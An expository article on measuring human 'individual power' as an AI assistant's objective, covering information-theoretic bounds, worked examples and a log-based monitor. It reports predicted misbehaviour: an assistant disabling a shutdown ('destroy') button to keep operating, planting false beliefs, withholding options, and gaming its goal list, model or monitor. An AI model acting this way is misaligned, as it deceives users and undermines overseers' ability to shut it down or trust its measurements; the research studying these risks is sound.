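Goal attainment depends on how the person would act in pursuit of each goal, so the assistant needs a model of that behaviour. Heitzig and Potham sketch one in which people sometimes follow habits and social norms and otherwise choose by Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions more likely but not certain. The model also includes people's possibly mistaken beliefs about what others will do.

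Such a model gives the assistant a reason to limit the number of options it offers. Suppose a person wants one item from a menu of $k$ and chooses it with probability $e^{\beta_h}/(e^{\beta_h} + k - 1)$, where a higher $\beta_h$ means more reliable choices. With $\zeta = 2$, individual power is highest at about $k = e^{\beta_h} - 1$. The table uses $\beta_h = 2$.

| Items on the menu | Chance of choosing the wanted item | Individual power | Capacity |
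|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

An assistant that maximised capacity would keep adding items, while one that maximised individual power would stop at six.

The same reasoning leads the assistant to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each exchange takes one step at a discount of 0.99. If the assistant obeys at once, goal attainment is 0.89. If it asks once whether the person is sure, and starts again when the two answers differ, goal attainment rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay.

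Some of the behaviour Heitzig and Potham predict is less welcome. In a model with one button that pauses the assistant and another that destroys it, the assistant usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. They also expect that an assistant might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped those people attain more goals. They analyse only small models and have not yet trained an assistant on this objective.

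### Combining several people's power

For a group of people, Heitzig and Potham replace the plain sum with

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where $\xi$ sets how strongly the score favours those with little power. Once someone has a great deal of power, a further increase adds almost nothing. If $k$ is at most $2^\xi - 1$, a fall from 1 bit to zero for one person outweighs any gain for $k$ others who start with 1 bit. With $\xi = 2$, this protects one person against three.

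In the simplified hallway, an assistant maximising a plain sum left the user trapped when freeing them would have lowered each of two bystanders' scores by 0.65 bits. If those scores are treated as individual powers, the new formula with $\xi = 1$ also ranks leaving the user trapped above freeing them, by a narrow margin ($-0.83$ against $-0.86$). With $\xi = 2$, freeing the user scores higher ($-0.14$ against $-0.38$). The axioms require only that $\xi$ be positive, so they don't determine which of these decisions is right.

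The full objective combines the values of $P$ over time and over uncertain futures, with further settings for how much to penalise uneven or uncertain power. In total, six settings express value judgements. The assistant maximises the objective only softly, giving better actions a higher probability without always taking the best one, because the formula may leave out something important about power.

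### A chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, connect individual power with empowerment in a preprint dated November 2026. According to the preprint, the language model Claude drafted the text, did the mathematical derivations and wrote the code, while one of the researchers directed the work and revised the prose. The researchers used fresh copies of Claude and Google's Gemini to look for errors, and they take full responsibility for the paper. The main proofs are short and use standard theorems, and a reader can check the small examples by hand.

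They assume that a person has one goal $G$, equally likely to be any of $N$ candidates, and keeps it for $T$ steps. The sequence of states during that time is the trajectory $\xi$. No trajectory satisfies two goals. If the person reaches several targets in turn, only the first counts. The assistant's behaviour can depend on the current state but not on the goal. Then

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A\to\xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(s)$$

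*Goal revelation*, $I(G;\xi\mid s)$, measures how much someone who watches the trajectory learns about the person's goal. It can't exceed $\log_2 N$.

The *attainment floor*, $B(s)$, turns individual power into a minimum for goal revelation. Imagine an observer who checks which goal the trajectory satisfies and guesses that the person wanted it. The observer is right at least as often as the person succeeds. *Fano's inequality* limits how uncertain someone can remain when they guess wrong with probability $e$, which gives

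$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h_2(e) - e\log_2(N-1), \qquad e = 1 - \frac{2^{I_h(s)}}{N}$$

Here $h_2(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. The floor is zero if $e$ is at least the error rate of random guessing. With $\zeta = 1$ and no discount, $e$ is the average failure rate.

*Realised directed information*, $I(A\to\xi\mid s)$, is the information that the person's actual behaviour sends into the future:

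$$I(A\to\xi\mid s) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\, S_t \mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1})$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far improve a prediction of the next state from the earlier states. The observer doesn't know the goal, so a person who pursues different goals in different ways generates information even if each pursuit is completely predictable. Directed information is at least as large as goal revelation because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. The two are equal if the person always pursues a given goal in the same way.

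The last quantity, $\mathcal{E}(s)$, is closed-loop capacity for the whole trajectory. It is the largest directed information that any behaviour, including the person's own, could generate.

The noisy example used for the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm illustrates all four quantities. Action 1 always leads to outcome A, and action 2 leads to A or B with equal chance. Suppose the person is equally likely to want A or B, and takes the best action for that goal. They succeed every time with A and half the time with B, so the average failure rate is 25% and the floor at $\zeta = 1$ is 0.19 bits. They take both actions equally often, so goal revelation and directed information are both 0.31 bits. Capacity is 0.32 bits.

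In this example, individual power is $\log_2 1.5 = 0.58$ bits at $\zeta = 1$, well above capacity, so it is not part of the chain. Only the floor derived from it is certain to stay below the other quantities.

### Four rooms and seven toggles

A high value at the upper end of the chain does not guarantee a high value lower down. To show this, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person in a hub with four rooms off it. The person wants to enter one of the rooms and has three steps. A board in the hub has seven toggle switches that affect nothing else. At each step, the person can try to enter a room, flip a toggle or wait. The assistant can make either the doors or the toggles work, but not both.

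If the toggles work, the person can flip one of the seven at each step or do anything else, which changes nothing. Eight distinguishable choices at each of three steps give $8^3 = 512$ trajectories, or 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hub throughout, which gives $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ trajectories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised capacity would therefore shut the doors and switch on the toggles.

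Part of this difference comes from counting the order and timing of actions, which the earlier definition of empowerment ignores. But counting only final states gives the same ranking. In three steps, the person can flip up to three different toggles, which gives $1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64$ boards, or 6 bits. With working doors, the person can end up in 5 locations (the hub or one of the four rooms), or 2.32 bits.

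The order reverses if the estimate uses the behaviour of someone who wants to enter a room. While the doors are blocked, this person keeps trying them without effect, so the trajectory carries no information. When the doors work, the person goes straight to one of four equally likely rooms, so the trajectory carries 2 bits.

| What works | Capacity, trajectories | Capacity, final states | Information from goal-seeking behaviour | Goal attainment |
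|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggles | 9 bits | 6 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2.32 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

The problem arises even on a small board. Two toggles give $3^3 = 27$ trajectories, more than the 13 that the doors allow. For final states, three toggles are enough.

The reversal in favour of the doors depends on the person persisting with them. If they gave up and flipped toggles at random out of boredom, their behaviour could generate up to 9 bits of directed information. An assistant trained on records of that behaviour might conclude that the toggles mattered to them. Even then, goal revelation would not exceed 2 bits, because there are only four goals.

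### The right information and the wrong outcome

Goal revelation can also be high when the person never gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider an interface for two equally likely goals. It brings about the intended goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. If somebody swaps the connections, trying for either goal brings about the other, again 90% of the time.

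| Interface | Goal revelation | Goal attainment | Attainment floor at $\zeta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Swapped | 0.9 bits | 0% | 0 bits |

An observer who knows about the swap learns just as much about the person's goal as before. Mutual information depends on whether different goals lead to different trajectories, not on whether each trajectory achieves the person's goal. The same holds for any number of equally likely goals, as long as the results are rearranged so that each goal now leads to the result of a different one. This generalises the scrambled keyboard that Reddy and colleagues described. An assistant rewarded for goal revelation would gain no reward by repairing the connections.

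The proof assumes that people keep acting as they did before the swap. Someone who worked out what had happened could try for the opposite goal and again succeed 90% of the time. If the assistant's model assumed that people always know the wiring, individual power would be the same for both interfaces. Likewise, if the model assumed that people could break the code, the encrypting box would get a very high score. Individual power detects these failures only if the assistant models what people don't know.

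### Fifty thousand random states

The toggles and the swap are deliberate worst cases. To compare the measures in less contrived settings, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions and a horizon of one step, and each action led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. The five outcomes were the goals, and the person always chose the action most likely to produce the one they wanted.

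On average, capacity was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. This order held in all 50,000 states, but the theorem guarantees it, so the result is mainly a check on the code. Average individual power was 1.23 bits at $\zeta = 1$, more than twice the average capacity.

The same state ranked highest for capacity and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and for goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this agreement to a coin flip. When the measures disagreed, the difference was usually small. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Across all states, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.75 between capacity and goal revelation and 0.58 between capacity and the floor. Agreement fell as the number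 of actions and goals grew.

Someone who watches a trajectory may fail to identify the person's goal because different actions led by chance to the same outcome, or because the person would have acted the same way for two different goals. Of the 2.32 bits needed to identify one of five goals, 1.69 stayed hidden for the first reason and 0.14 for the second.

These environments favour agreement between influence and goal attainment, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge. Every outcome is a possible goal, so there are no useless toggles, and nobody has swapped any connections. The simulation suggests that capacity is a reasonable guide where all influence is relevant to some goal. It can't show how often that is true of a kitchen or a computer.

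### A monitor based on interaction logs

An attainment floor requires knowing how well people would do at every goal, including those they never pursue. For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a different floor that operators could estimate from logs:

$$I(G;\xi\mid s) \ge p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{K}{N}$$

Here $p$ is the share of interactions in which people attained the goal they were pursuing, and $K$ is the average number of listed goals an interaction satisfied, intended or not. Dividing $K$ by the number of goals $N$ gives the success rate expected by chance. Unlike the attainment floor, this floor also works when a trajectory satisfies several goals at once.

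Suppose an office assistant handles eight kinds of request, and each conversation satisfies one of them on average. If people get what they asked for 75% of the time, the floor is 1.49 bits out of a possible 3. At 50%, it falls to 0.60 bits. An operator could treat such a fall as a warning that users are losing power.

The lower bound can't be interpreted without the success rate. In a lift with two floors, correct buttons give a success rate of $p = 1$ and a chance rate of $q = 1/2$, so the lower bound is 1 bit. Swapped buttons give $p = 0$ and the same $q$, and the lower bound is again 1 bit, although everyone arrives at the wrong floor. A high value is therefore good news only if success exceeds chance. For many purposes, the success rate alone may be the better warning.

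The formula also needs a record of what each person was trying to do and reliable labels for which goals each interaction satisfied. Logs omit goals that people have given up on. If a system always refuses one kind of request, users may stop making it, and the recorded success rate rises even though they can do less than before. The formula assumes that all goals on the list are equally common, so it would not reflect this change.

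Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have not tried the monitor on logs from a real system. They advise against using its measurement as a reward, since a system trained that way would learn to distort the measurement.

### Choosing the goals and the model

Individual power is higher with the doors than with the toggles only because the list of goals contains rooms and no toggle positions. If the designer listed every possible state as a separate goal, a person who knew how the toggles worked could attain any of 64 boards within three steps. With no discount, their individual power would be 6 bits, compared with 2.32 bits with working doors. These are the same figures as for capacity over final states. Heitzig and Potham offer a version of such a list as a way to avoid choosing goals by hand, but using it would again rank the toggles above the doors.

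A hand-written list of goals can distort the ranking too. If it contains "leave the building" and "have lunch", unlocking the front door and stocking the kitchen each add one attainable goal. If the designer divides lunch into eight dishes, stocking the kitchen adds eight goals, while unlocking the door still adds one. Heitzig and Potham warn about goals that come in many variants and goals that are broader than others.

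One remedy is to weight the goals by how likely people are to have them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could update these weights as it observes a person, which would gradually turn individual power into goal inference. The more the assistant relied on the weights, the more it would risk the errors of goal inference, such as neglecting a goal it wrongly considers unlikely. Equal weights avoid that error, but they count rare goals as much as common ones.

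The model of the person matters just as much. In the menu example, the best number of items is 2 if $\beta_h = 1$ and 19 if $\beta_h = 3$. An assistant that underestimates people would withhold options they could have used, and could defend this as increasing their power. The attainment floor applies to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

If the assistant can influence the list of goals or the model, it can raise its score without helping anyone. It might drop difficult goals in favour of easy ones, or adopt a model that overstates what people can do. Heitzig and Potham call this risk "wishful thinking" and ask for independent attempts to break the approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a companion manuscript examines how an assistant could manipulate the list and how a different system design might prevent this.
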